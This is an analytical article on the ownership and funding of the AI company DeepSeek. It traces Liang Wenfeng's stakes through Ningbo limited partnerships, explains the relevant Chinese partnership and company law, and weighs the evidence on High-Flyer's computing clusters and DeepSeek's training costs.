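# Who owns and finances DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng, the High-Flyer fund group and their holding partnerships

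## DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the records that describe them

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots. High-Flyer (幻方) is a group of Chinese fund-management companies that use computer models to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, controls both.

High-Flyer is older than DeepSeek. In 2015 Liang and Xu Jin, who had both studied at Zhejiang University, founded the company now called Zhejiang Jiuzhang Asset Management Co. (浙江九章资产), which is at the top of the fund business. In February 2016 they and Zheng Dawei, another classmate, set up the group's main fund manager, a partnership called Ningbo High-Flyer Quant (宁波幻方量化). The group is a quantitative trader, meaning that statistical models choose its trades instead of a human portfolio manager, and machine learning gradually took over that work. By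 December 2025 High-Flyer managed about $10 billion.

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research body that would pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) and stay out of stock trading. That body became DeepSeek. Its operating company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co. (杭州深度求索), was registered in Hangzhou on 17 July 2023. Most people outside the field first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled OpenAI's and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

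Outsiders had little evidence of who owned and financed DeepSeek. Unlike a listed company, it published no accounts, and because Liang kept outside investors away until 2026, it had none of the funding rounds that venture-backed start-ups usually announce. Whoever holds the votes in DeepSeek can decide whether it keeps giving away its models, how much it spends on chips and whom it admits as a shareholder, while whoever funds it can cut off the money. Chinese company structures make it easy for one person to hold the votes, another to supply the money and a third to collect most of the profit.

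### How one partner can hold the votes

Several of the links between Liang and DeepSeek are limited partnerships (有限合伙). Under the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Partnerships* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2006), such a partnership has two classes of partner. A general partner runs the business and has unlimited liability for its debts. Limited partners put in money and risk only the amount they have promised to contribute. They may not manage the partnership or represent it to outsiders, but they can take part in deciding whether a general partner joins or leaves, obtain the audited financial statements, and sue when someone infringes their interests.

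A general partner has unlimited liability, so founders often use a small company as the general partner instead of taking the role themselves. The company's shareholders risk only their contributions to it, and whoever controls the company runs the partnership. State-owned enterprises and listed companies cannot be general partners, so they can join a limited partnership directly only as limited partners.

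In a hypothetical company, a partnership holds 60% of the registered capital. The founder, as general partner, contributed 1% of the partnership's money, and forty employees, as limited partners, contributed the other 99%. The founder runs the partnership and casts its entire 60% of the votes at the company's shareholders' meetings. The employees have no vote in the company because the partnership, not its individual partners, is the shareholder. For the same reason, the shareholder's right to inspect the company's accounts belongs to the partnership.

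Suppose the founder also owns 10% of the company directly, and an unrelated shareholder owns the remaining 30%. The founder now casts 70% of the votes. The founder's economic share is far smaller. To find it, one multiplies the percentages along each path from the person to the company and then adds the paths:

10% + (1% × 60%) = 10.6%

This figure, the effective stake, is an arithmetical estimate with no legal force. It assumes that partners share profits in proportion to their capital, but the Partnership Law lets them divide profits however their agreement provides. They divide profits in proportion to the capital each has actually paid in only if the agreement is silent and they cannot settle the matter between them. A general partner with 1% of the capital might take 20% of the gains, as fund managers often do.

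The agreement can also narrow the general partner's power. It must set out the limits of that power and the conditions for expelling a managing partner, and it may require the general partner to consult the other partners before a vote. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, the partnership needs every partner's consent to dispose of its property rights, which would ordinarily include shares. A general partner who can vote a shareholding freely may therefore still need the other partners' consent to sell it.

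### The two-thirds vote and the price of a share

The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023) governs the company itself. Shareholders of a limited liability company vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless the articles of association, the company's internal constitution, provide otherwise. An ordinary resolution, which is enough to elect or remove directors, needs more than half of the votes. Some decisions need at least two-thirds: amending the articles, raising or lowering the registered capital, merging, dividing, dissolving, and changing the company's legal form. A shareholder with more than one third of the votes can therefore block any of these. This includes admitting an investor by issuing new equity, because the company has to raise its registered capital to do so.

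Registered capital is the total that shareholders have subscribed, as entered in the company register. Each shareholder's part of that total determines their percentage holding, and it can be far less than what they paid. In the invented company, a new investor offers 1 billion yuan for a 20% holding. The company raises its registered capital from 10 million to 12.5 million yuan and assigns the added 2.5 million to the investor. The other 997.5 million yuan goes into a reserve in the company's own books, and the price is 400 times the amount registered to the investor.

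The deal also cuts the founder's votes to 56%, as the partnership's holding falls from 60% to 48% and the founder's direct holding from 10% to 8%. That is still enough to elect the directors, but no longer enough to amend the articles or approve the next capital increase. If the investor instead puts the money into a second partnership, with the founder again as general partner, the founder also casts the votes of the new 20% holding. The founder then has 76% of the votes, more than before the sale, even though the founder's effective stake has dropped to about 8.5%. DeepSeek's 2026 investors came in through partnerships of this kind.

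Chinese Company Law calls the person at the end of such a chain the actual controller (实际控制人), defined as anyone able to direct a company in practice, whether by investment, contract or some other arrangement. The definition sets no minimum percentage, so the founder in the example is the actual controller at 10.6% and would still be at 1%. An actual controller need not be a shareholder at all. A "controlling shareholder", by contrast, is someone who holds more than half of the capital, or who holds less but has enough votes to materially influence resolutions.

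An actual controller may not use related-party dealings to harm the company, and must compensate for any loss they cause. If the company proposes to guarantee the controller's debts, shareholders under that person's control may not vote, and the other shareholders decide. This rule would apply, for example, if Liang wanted DeepSeek to guarantee a loan to him. Limited partners would still have no vote, because only the company's shareholders can vote.

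### What the records can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on DeepSeek's ownership and finances. They differ most in what they reveal about money.

| Record | Names and percentages | Cash paid | Loans | Side agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National company register | Yes | Only contributions to registered capital | Only pledges and mortgages that secure them | No |
| Qichacha, Tianyancha, WireScreen | Yes, with calculated stakes | As in the register | As in the register | No |
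| AMAC's list of fund managers | For fund managers only | Only contributions to registered capital | No | No |
| Company papers and statements | Seldom | Sometimes, on the company's word | At the company's choice | At the company's choice |
| Press reports from unnamed sources | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The register, formally the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, is the basis for the rest. For a limited liability company, it lists the shareholders' names, the registered capital, and the amount each shareholder has subscribed and paid, with the method and date. Shareholders may contribute equipment, intellectual property or shares in other companies instead of cash. Under the 2023 law, they have five years from a company's founding to pay in full. Companies that registered before July 2024, as DeepSeek did, must gradually bring longer schedules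 into line. The register can therefore show a large subscribed sum for years before shareholders pay any of it.

Companies write most of this information themselves. The current measures on company registration, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *公司登记管理实施办法* (2024), make applicants responsible for the truth of what they submit. A company that misstates its shareholders' contributions, or fails to make them public, can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, which is small compared with the deals in question. Registration fraud carries heavier fines, and the authorities can revoke the business licence. These penalties give some reason to trust the names and percentages, but they offer less protection against nominees, who hold shares in their own names under private contracts with someone else.

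The records can also be out of date. The same regulator's earlier rules, *中华人民共和国市场主体登记管理条例实施细则* (2022), allow 30 days after a decision to apply for a change of registration. The State Council's *Interim Regulations on Enterprise Information Disclosure (Revised in 2024)* (2024) then give the authorities 20 working days to publish the information. Two months can pass before a deal appears in the public records, and investors may have agreed the terms well before the formal decision.

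Ordinary readers cannot see the partnership agreement, which sets profit shares and the limits on the general partner. Partnerships must file it with the registration authority, as companies must file their articles, under the State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on the Registration* (2021). But the regulator's 2022 rules open the archive only to state bodies, the business itself and lawyers working on a matter that concerns it, and let provincial regulators set further terms of access. No rule explicitly makes the agreement secret, but it is fairly safe to infer from this list that the public cannot read it. In DeepSeek's case, the public can therefore learn from the register who a general partner is, but not what that partner has promised the other partners.

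Loans are even harder to trace in the public records. The State Council's disclosure regulations require the authorities to publish pledges of shares and mortgages over movable property, so a loan secured on Liang's shares in DeepSeek should appear. An unsecured loan from High-Flyer to DeepSeek is not among the listed items. High-Flyer could also buy computers for DeepSeek to use, or pay DeepSeek's staff, without changing anyone's recorded shareholding. Company accounts would normally reveal such support. Chinese companies report their assets, liabilities, income and profit to the authorities every year, but according to the law firm Gide, the 2014 disclosure rules let them choose whether to make those figures public.

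Commercial databases compile and link the register's entries, trace a person's holdings through layers of companies, and calculate the resulting stake. Qichacha and Tianyancha serve mainly Chinese users, and WireScreen serves foreign ones. In *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies* (2025), David Barboza, WireScreen's co-founder and chief executive, reported that Liang held 84% of DeepSeek and 85% of High-Flyer, had personal stakes in more than 22 companies, and had built DeepSeek "officially, with private and not state capital". The qualifier "officially" is apt because a database built on filings has the same gaps as the filings.

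Barboza does not set out the ownership paths behind the two percentages, so readers cannot tell whether they are shares of the votes or of the value. The article also promotes WireScreen's own product and contains at least one error. It dates the release of DeepSeek Coder, an early programming model, to May 2023, two months before DeepSeek entered the register. The percentages may still be right, but these problems are a reason to recalculate them from the filings.

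Private fund managers must register with the Asset Management Association of China (AMAC), whose public list offers a partial check on their company filings. Each entry includes the manager's registered and paid-in capital, its investors and its actual controller. Managers supply these details to AMAC separately from their company filings, so agreement between the two is some evidence that they are accurate, although both come from the same people. The list covers High-Flyer's fund managers. DeepSeek manages no funds and is not listed as a manager, and entries do not show what a manager's owners did with their profits.

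The company's own statements are often the closest thing to direct evidence of the money spent on computing. DeepSeek's technical papers describe the hardware its researchers used, and High-Flyer and Liang have spoken publicly about buying chips and funding research. These accounts are valuable because they come from people who were involved, but they are unaudited. A paper may give the number of processors without identifying who bought them, and a stated training cost may exclude hardware purchases, salaries and failed experiments.

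Press reports based on unnamed sources cover matters that filings omit, such as the price of a round, a founder's own contribution or a promise to investors about votes. But readers cannot tell who the sources are, and during a fundraising a source may be a banker or would-be investor with an interest in the reported figure. A filing can be used to check part of such a report. If a newspaper reports that an investor paid 1 billion yuan for 20% of the invented company above, an entry of 2.5 million yuan in a registered capital of 12.5 million would confirm the 20%. It would not confirm the price, because the entry would be the same if the investor had paid 100 million yuan or 10 billion.

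## What company and fund-manager records show about ownership before April 2026

From August 2023 until April 2026, DeepSeek had two registered shareholders. Liang Wenfeng directly held 1% (100,000 yuan of registered capital), and a limited partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en (宁波程恩), held the other 99% (9.9 million yuan). All of this capital was paid in. Most of the percentages below come from *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile that the American data firm Exovera compiled from Chinese commercial databases a few days after the fall in Nvidia's shares.

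### The partnerships above DeepSeek

Ningbo Cheng'en had three partners. Liang had 50.1% of it, and a second partnership, Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao (宁波程信柔兆), had 49.8%. A small company called Ningbo Chengpu (宁波程普) had the last 0.1% and ran Ningbo Cheng'en as its general partner. Ningbo Chengpu was also the general partner of Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao. Liang's effective stake was about 68.21% in each of these two minor partners, so their holdings can go into the sum together:

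1% + 99% × (50.1% + 49.9% × 68.21%) = 84.3%

Exovera lists Liang's total stake as 84.29%. The sum of his direct and indirect holdings also accounts for the 84% that Barboza of WireScreen reported without a derivation, so both figures measure economic value, not votes. Caproasia's *China AI Startup DeepSeek to Raise $7.4 Billion* (2026) puts Liang's total at 84.3% after a capital increase in April 2026, but the sum reaches that number only with his old direct holding of 1%.

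Liang's share of the votes was higher, very probably 100%. Ningbo Chengpu, a company with a registered capital of 30,000 yuan, cast the votes for Ningbo Cheng'en's 99% stake, so whoever controlled Ningbo Chengpu controlled nearly every vote in DeepSeek. Liang's 50.1% of Ningbo Cheng'en carried most of the economic interest but no right to manage the partnership. If Liang held the 68.21% of Ningbo Chengpu directly, and its articles followed the default in the Company Law, he could amend those articles alone, since 68.21% is just over two-thirds. Exovera does not name Ningbo Chengpu's shareholders, so direct ownership is an assumption.

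The legal representative of Ningbo Chengpu, the person who signs for it, was Liang Jian (梁键), High-Flyer's marketing director. A legal representative does not have to hold shares. (Below, "Liang" alone means Liang Wenfeng.)

Other people owned the remaining 15.7% of DeepSeek's value. Exovera names Zheng Dawei, Li Huan (李欢) and Chen Zhe (陈哲), "and others", as Liang's partners in Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao. Feng Yuchen (冯雨晨, 2026), in *梁文锋带飞同学*, put the combined holding of these three at about 9.5% of DeepSeek in October 2026, when later capital increases had cut Ningbo Cheng'en's share to 60.19%. Scaled back to the earlier 99%, that is:

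9.5% × 99 ÷ 60.19 = 15.6%

By this estimate, the three held nearly all of the minority share, and the "others" had at most about 0.2% between them. The estimate assumes that the partners kept the same proportions from January 2025 to October 2026, and that Feng had figures for each of the three holdings rather than crediting the three with everything that was not Liang's.

Feng describes Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao as a vehicle for senior staff of both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, but the three people named all made their careers at High-Flyer after studying at Zhejiang University. Li and Zheng jointly led High-Flyer's AI work, and Chen was its chief strategy officer. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek's researchers had almost no registered equity before 2026, though they may have been promised shares by contract.

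DeepSeek was registered on 17 July 2023, before the partnerships that came to hold it. Ningbo Chengpu was registered on 24 July, Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao on 26 July and Ningbo Cheng'en on 31 July. In August DeepSeek changed its registered capital to 10 million yuan and recorded Ningbo Cheng'en as its investor. Somebody else must have held those shares for the first two weeks, but Exovera does not identify the holder. It does repeat a report that Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management, a company in the fund business, established DeepSeek. If that company was also the first shareholder, DeepSeek started as a High-Flyer subsidiary and stopped being one within a month.

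DeepSeek's wholly owned Beijing subsidiary has a similar gap in its ownership history. It dates from 16 May 2023, two months before its parent, so it also had an earlier owner. Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that High-Flyer gave the name DeepSeek to its "new independent organization" for large models that same month.

### The fund branch

Liang held 85% of Zhejiang Jiuzhang, the top company of the fund business. Zhejiang Jiuzhang held 99% of Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management (宁波幻方投资管理), and Xu Jin, Liang's co-founder, held 1%. Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management was the general partner of Ningbo High-Flyer Quant, the group's main fund manager, and held 1% of its capital. Ningbo Chengcai (宁波程采), a partnership dating from May 2021, held the other 99%.

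Zhejiang Jiuzhang therefore controlled the main fund manager with an economic interest of only 0.99% (99% × 1%). If Ningbo High-Flyer Quant shared its profits in proportion to capital, nearly all of them went to the partners of Ningbo Chengcai.

Exovera puts Liang's effective stake in Ningbo High-Flyer Quant at 76.11%. Less than one percentage point of this came through Zhejiang Jiuzhang, which means that Liang's effective stake in Ningbo Chengcai must have been about 76%:

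1% × 84.15% + 99% × 76.03% = 76.11%

A table that Exovera took from the database Qizhidao gives nearly the same result. Its larger entries list Liang with 50.1% of Ningbo Chengcai, the partnership Shanghai Huiyi Jiangchen (上海荟怡江宸) with 37.4%, and "Zheng Da" with 11.8%. "Zheng Da" is probably Zheng Dawei, with the rare final character missing. Liang's effective stake in the Shanghai partnership was 68.2%, so his total stake in Ningbo Chengcai comes to 75.6% (50.1% + 37.4% × 68.2%). Small holdings of about 0.1% each could account for the rest.

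The two branches look very much alike when set side by side.

| | DeepSeek branch | Fund branch |
|---|---|---|
| Operating business | DeepSeek | Ningbo High-Flyer Quant |
| Holder of 99% | Ningbo Cheng'en | Ningbo Chengcai |
| Holder of 1% | Liang | Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management (general partner) |
| General partner of the 99% holder | Ningbo Chengpu | Ningbo Chenghe |
| Liang's direct share of the 99% holder | 50.1% | 50.1% |
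| Partnership shared with colleagues | Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao | Shanghai Huiyi Jiangchen |
| Liang's effective stake in that partnership | 68.21% | 68.20% |
| Liang's effective stake in the business | 84.3% | 76.1% |

The Shanghai partnership dates from February 2023, five months before its counterpart, so Liang and the others probably reused the fund branch's design for DeepSeek. The owners were not all the same. Xu Jin was a partner in Shanghai Huiyi Jiangchen and a shareholder in Ningbo Chenghe (宁波程禾), the general partner on the fund side. Exovera does not name Xu among the DeepSeek branch's owners, and under the estimate above Xu could hold at most a very small stake in it.

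The Qizhidao table lists Ningbo Cheng'en and DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary as "collaborative shareholders" in Ningbo Chengcai, with 0.1% each. Taken literally, this would mean that the DeepSeek side owns a tiny part of the fund side. But the table also lists Ningbo Chengcai as a shareholder in itself, so the literal reading is unreliable. Even if it were correct, it would not give High-Flyer any shares in DeepSeek.

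Liang's stakes in the fund companies were stable. In July 2026, Zheng Xutong (郑栩彤, 2026) reported in *旗下近两百只基金申购，梁文锋打新长鑫科技*, citing Tianyancha, that he still held 85% of Zhejiang Jiuzhang and more than 75% of Ningbo High-Flyer Quant.

### The managers' registration with AMAC

Zhejiang Jiuzhang is both a fund manager and a holding company. High-Flyer's website dates the AMAC-regulated business of Zhejiang Jiuzhang to 2015 and that of Ningbo High-Flyer Quant to 2016. A third company, in Hong Kong, has held a licence from the city's securities regulator since 2019. Both mainland managers were still active in July 2026, when 153 funds of Ningbo High-Flyer Quant and 41 of Zhejiang Jiuzhang bid for shares in the stock-market listing of the chipmaker CXMT. Liang is the actual controller of both managers, according to 华尔街见闻's *113家私募打新长鑫科技获配，梁文锋旗下幻方、九章拿下私募最大份额* (2026), a news item that relays public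 records via the Shanghai outlet The Paper.

When the two managers registered, AMAC's *私募投资基金管理人登记和基金备案办法（试行）* (2014) required each to file details of its ownership, senior staff and funds. *头部量化核心人才 “自立门户”， Two Sigma背景袁锴完成私募备案* (佳尔, 2026) named the senior staff listed in a newly registered manager's AMAC entry, including the person responsible for filing information with AMAC, and gave their earlier jobs month by month.

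Exovera lists Xu Jin as Zhejiang Jiuzhang's legal representative, technical director and fund manager, and reports that Xu's positions were later suspended because of family matters. Liang and Zheng Dawei were managing directors, and Chen Zhe was deputy general manager and chief strategy officer. At Ningbo High-Flyer Quant, Wang Miaojun (王苗军) rose from compliance director to head of compliance and risk control in April 2024. According to Feng, the chief executive by October 2026 was Lu Zhengzhe (陆政哲), another Zhejiang University graduate.

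A manager has ten working days to report a change of shareholders or partners to AMAC, according to *管理人登记信息变更业务流程图及登记备案动态发布* (2024), by Zhou Lin, Hu Yao and Xia Mingyu of the law firm Han Kun. AMAC also requires its records to match the company register. Liang Xiaoxuan (梁晓璇, 2026) reports in *基金业协会披露私募登记备案典型案例* that AMAC stopped accepting new funds from one manager that had updated the register in 2024 but never told AMAC. If the two sets of records agree, it is therefore partly because AMAC requires them to.

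Securities rules may also help explain why Liang put DeepSeek under partnerships separate from the fund business. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's *关于加强私募投资基金监管的若干规定* (2020) bars private fund managers from engaging, directly or indirectly, in business that conflicts with fund management or is unrelated to it. Developing a general-purpose chatbot would be hard to fit within that limit. A person who controls two managers, as Liang does, must also justify having both and disclose how they divide the work. The link between these rules and DeepSeek's structure is an inference, since company filings do not record motives.

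### Whether DeepSeek is a High-Flyer subsidiary

From August 2023, these records show no High-Flyer fund manager holding DeepSeek shares, either directly or through a partnership. The two ownership chains meet only in Liang and a few colleagues, so DeepSeek and the fund managers are sister businesses under one controller rather than parent and subsidiary. Wikipedia and much of the press describe DeepSeek as owned by High-Flyer, which is not literally true for this period.

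One table in Exovera's profile seems to contradict this, but it almost certainly lists Liang's personal effective stakes under the wrong heading. As labelled, the table shows the Zhejiang Jiuzhang group holding 84.29% of DeepSeek, which would clearly make DeepSeek a subsidiary. But the first line lists Zhejiang Jiuzhang itself at 85%, and a company cannot own 85% of itself. That 85% is Liang's stake. The next figure, 84.15% for Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management, is 85% × 99%, and DeepSeek's 84.29% is the result of the earlier calculation.

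The fund managers own no shares in DeepSeek, so if Liang sold Zhejiang Jiuzhang, the buyer would get the fund business but no part of DeepSeek. A fund manager's creditors could not seize DeepSeek shares either. Dividends from DeepSeek would go to Liang and the three classmates without passing through High-Flyer, and Xu Jin, a founder of the fund business, would receive little or nothing.

The looser phrase is still defensible, because "High-Flyer" is a better short answer than the name of a Ningbo partnership when someone asks where DeepSeek came from or who funded it early on. High-Flyer announced the research body that became DeepSeek and chose its name. *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (悟00000空, 2026) describes High-Flyer as having incubated DeepSeek, which Liang built on the fund group's resources. *从梁文锋到王琛* (徐行, July 2026) cites press reports in which Liang said that High-Flyer, as the funder, could provide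 an ample research budget.

The registration details also suggest a shared back office. DeepSeek gave its address as room 1201 of the Huijin International Building, at 169 Huancheng North Road in Hangzhou, and Zhejiang Jiuzhang gave the 14th floor of the same building. Exovera lists a single telephone number for DeepSeek, its Beijing subsidiary, Zhejiang Jiuzhang, Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management and Ningbo High-Flyer Quant. Five companies in three cities are very unlikely to share a number by chance, though it may mean only that one administrator handled all their filings.

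The overlap in personnel between High-Flyer and DeepSeek is more revealing. Wang Miaojun, the head of compliance at Ningbo High-Flyer Quant, was also DeepSeek's supervisor (监事), the officer who under Chinese law inspects a company's finances and monitors its management. So an employee of one of Liang's businesses was responsible for checking the other, which is legal and common in privately held groups but provides little independent scrutiny of dealings between the two. Liang Jian also had roles on both sides, as a High-Flyer executive who signed for the general partner above DeepSeek. Pei Tian (裴湉), DeepSeek's executive director and general manager, held a share in a partnership called Ningbo Chengcai Zhanmeng (宁波程采旃蒙). Its name suggests a link to the fund branch, though Exovera does not report what it owned.

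High-Flyer may also have employed some of DeepSeek's researchers. Exovera counts 139 research and development staff at DeepSeek, but only 4 people with social insurance through the Hangzhou company and 14 through the Beijing one. Zhejiang Jiuzhang had 36 and Ningbo High-Flyer Quant had 76. But the insurance figures are undated and may go back to 2023, when DeepSeek was a few months old. Chinese companies also sometimes insure staff through agencies.

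High-Flyer's website lists its three licensed fund managers as subsidiaries but not DeepSeek. This is consistent with the ownership records but adds little to them, because the passage covers only regulated fund business, which DeepSeek is not part of. The shareholdings are much better evidence and establish who owned DeepSeek. The shared staff and premises make it likely that Liang ran the two businesses as one group from day to day. The phrase "affiliated with High-Flyer" fits both the ownership and the working relationship.

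### Dealings between the two branches

The branches own no shares in each other, so any support High-Flyer gave DeepSeek after August 2023 had to take a form that left shareholdings unchanged, such as a loan or a service contract to use High-Flyer's computers. The securities regulator's rules forbid private lending by fund managers, but Liang could draw profits from the fund business and lend them to DeepSeek personally.

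The terms of such dealings would matter to the minority owners, because Liang's stakes in the two businesses differed. If Ningbo High-Flyer Quant gave DeepSeek 100 million yuan worth of free computing, Liang would lose about 76 million yuan as an owner of the fund manager and gain about 84 million as an owner of DeepSeek, based on his effective stakes. The fund manager's other owners would together lose about 24 million, and DeepSeek's other owners would gain about 16 million. Zheng, Li and Chen had stakes in both businesses and would recover at least part of their loss. Xu Jin would recover almost nothing, unless DeepSeek paid for the computing or the partners had agreed on compensation among themselves.

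## What papers, statements and estimates show about who paid for the computing

High-Flyer built its two known computing clusters by the end of 2021, more than a year before it announced the research body that became DeepSeek, so the fund group paid for the first machines. It is less clear which company in the group spent the money and who has paid for newer chips.

### The Fire-Flyer clusters

In the May 2023 interview with Yu Lili, Liang said High-Flyer started with one graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models) and had 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and later 10,000. He said that once it had more than a few hundred, commercial data centres could no longer meet its needs, so it built its own server room.

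According to High-Flyer's website, the first cluster, Fire-Flyer I (萤火一号), cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 accelerator cards. It started running in 2020, and High-Flyer retired it after 18 months. Fire-Flyer II followed in 2021. It had around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan. Reuters journalist Baptista, who went through the company's websites and posts, noted that both were running long before Washington banned A100 exports to China in September 2022.

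*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) explains how High-Flyer kept the cost down. It put ordinary plug-in A100 cards into about 1,250 servers, eight to a server, instead of buying Nvidia's standard DGX machines, and used 122 network switches instead of 1,320. The cluster had about 80% of the performance of a DGX cluster at half the cost. The paper gives only relative prices, so it cannot confirm the 1 billion yuan, which is High-Flyer's own unaudited figure.

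High-Flyer also reports that the cluster ran for 56.74 million GPU-hours in one year, apparently 2022. That equals about 6,500 chips running around the clock, so the full 10,000 were probably not in place all year. About 27% of those hours were spare capacity that High-Flyer gave to research. In *开始使用 hfai* (2022), the company invited outside users to apply for accounts, so it was already lending out computing time before DeepSeek existed.

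### Who owned the machines

High-Flyer says that "High-Flyer AI" (Hangzhou High-Flyer AI Fundamental Research Co.), which it set up in 2019, bought Fire-Flyer II. This was a different company from DeepSeek and from the two mainland fund managers registered with AMAC. High-Flyer does not explain where the company got 1 billion yuan, though profits from the fund business are the most likely source.

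The ownership of High-Flyer AI is also uncertain. Baptista, citing corporate records, reports that Liang holds 55% of High-Flyer and 99% of its votes. Those figures don't match his holdings in either fund manager. Baptista gives High-Flyer's official name as Hangzhou Huanfang Technology, so the figures may describe a separate technology company in the group. Baptista also reports that High-Flyer owns patents on chip clusters, but a patent on a design does not show who owns the hardware.

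An and colleagues, who included Liang, wrote their paper as DeepSeek employees and said that "we" had deployed the cluster. DeepSeek did not exist in 2021, so "we" must refer to the people rather than the company. An and colleagues also thanked staff at both DeepSeek and High-Flyer Quant for four years of work designing, building and running the cluster, which they said was by then training DeepSeek's models. The engineers had also fitted connectors between pairs of chips specifically for language models.

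No public document shows that High-Flyer sold, leased or gave the machines to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's paid-in capital of 10 million yuan equals 1% of the cost of Fire-Flyer II. High-Flyer could have contributed the hardware to DeepSeek's reserves without raising its paid-in capital, but it more likely kept the machines and let DeepSeek use them. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the two businesses often shared staff and computing.

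### Liang's account of the funding

When Yu asked in 2023 where the research money came from, Liang cited the research budget of High-Flyer, "one of our funders". Liang added that High-Flyer was also giving hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect that money if necessary. Liang named no other funder. Talks with venture capitalists had gone badly because the investors wanted products soon and a way to sell their shares, while DeepSeek wanted to do research.

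Later accounts differ on where the money came from. In the introduction to its translation of a July 2024 interview by Yu, the newsletter ChinaTalk described DeepSeek as fully funded by High-Flyer. In June 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth. Both could be describing the same money, since much of Liang's wealth came from High-Flyer.

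Whether a High-Flyer company paid DeepSeek's bills directly matters mainly to High-Flyer's other owners, such as Xu Jin, who bore part of the cost only if it did. Baptista could not establish how much High-Flyer had invested in DeepSeek.

Liang also told Yu that electricity and maintenance cost only about 1% of the hardware price each year, or 10 million yuan for Fire-Flyer II. An and colleagues put the cluster's power use at just over 3 megawatts. At an assumed 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost about 16 million yuan a year, so Liang's figure looks somewhat low but is the right order of magnitude. Depreciation is a much larger expense. At Yu's suggested rate of 20% a year, Fire-Flyer II would lose 200 million yuan of value in its first year, though Liang thought the true rate was lower because old cards resold well.

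### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure covers one training run. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's researchers calculated that training their V3 model took 2.788 million hours of GPU time on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. They multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

Almost all of that time (2.664 million hours) went into pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. On the 2,048 chips that the researchers call "our cluster", the whole run would take about 57 days. They say the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It is also based on a notional rent of $2 an hour per chip, which nobody paid if High-Flyer or DeepSeek owned the chips.

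Owning a cluster costs far more than using it for two months. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's servers, with around 50,000 GPUs, cost about $1.6 billion. At roughly $32,000 per GPU, the 2,048 used for V3 would have cost about $66 million, or twelve times the training figure.

DeepSeek has not published its total research spending, which is larger still because it includes salaries, data and every experiment that failed or led to a later model. According to Patel and colleagues, a team took several months to develop one of DeepSeek's main inventions, a way of reducing the memory a model needs.

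| Cost | Amount | Source | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training V3 once | $5.576 million | DeepSeek's researchers | Earlier research and experiments |
| Building Fire-Flyer II | 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) | High-Flyer | Running costs, newer chips |
| All servers and their operation | $1.6 billion plus $944 million | Patel and colleagues | Most research salaries, data |
| All research | Undisclosed | None | |

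The press often presents the figure in the first row as if it covered what the last row covers. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026), for example, calls the sum of less than $6 million the "reported budget" for developing the model. The hardware estimates suggest that DeepSeek was a much heavier financial burden on High-Flyer than that sum implies.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

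The most widely repeated estimate, from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, is 50,000 Hopper GPUs, the Nvidia generation after the A100. ChinaTalk cited it as Patel's "best guess" in late 2024. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues published a partial breakdown of about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and H20s, with many more H20s on order. The remainder would be about 30,000 H20s. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared these chips across several sites and used them for both trading and AI research, so the estimate is not a count of DeepSeek's own property.

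Patel and colleagues derive the figure from their own model of chip supply, and their public analysis includes no invoices or shipping records. The H100s are the most doubtful part of the figure. The United States banned exports of the H100 to China at the same time as the A100, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had acknowledged using only H800s and H20s to train V2 and V3, according to Baptista. Patel and colleagues attribute the size of the stock to delays in export controls, but those delays explain the H800s better than the H100s.

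Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, made the stronger claim on television that month that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and was hiding them because of the export rules. Baptista noted that Wang offered no evidence, and Patel and colleagues specifically rejected that version. Wang may have misremembered Patel's estimate, so the matching number should not count as independent confirmation.

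The 10,000 A100s are better documented than the figure of 50,000 chips, which is one firm's estimate. A larger stock of newer chips is still likely, because a single cluster had 2,048 H800s and DeepSeek released many models.

### What the funds could supply

High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan at the start of 2026, and its funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, according to Bloomberg. Most of that money was not available to DeepSeek, because a fund's assets belong to its investors and the manager earns only fees, usually a small percentage of the assets plus a share of the gains.

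Suppose that 70 billion yuan was the year-end figure, that all growth during 2025 came from returns, and that the managers charged 1% of average assets and 20% of gains. The funds would then have started the year with 44.7 billion yuan and gained 25.3 billion:

- performance fee: 20% × 25.3 billion = 5.1 billion yuan
- management fee: 1% × 57.4 billion = 0.6 billion yuan

The total is about 5.6 billion yuan, or $800 million at 7 yuan to the dollar. Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund firm, gave Bloomberg a similar estimate of more than $700 million, based on the same fee terms.

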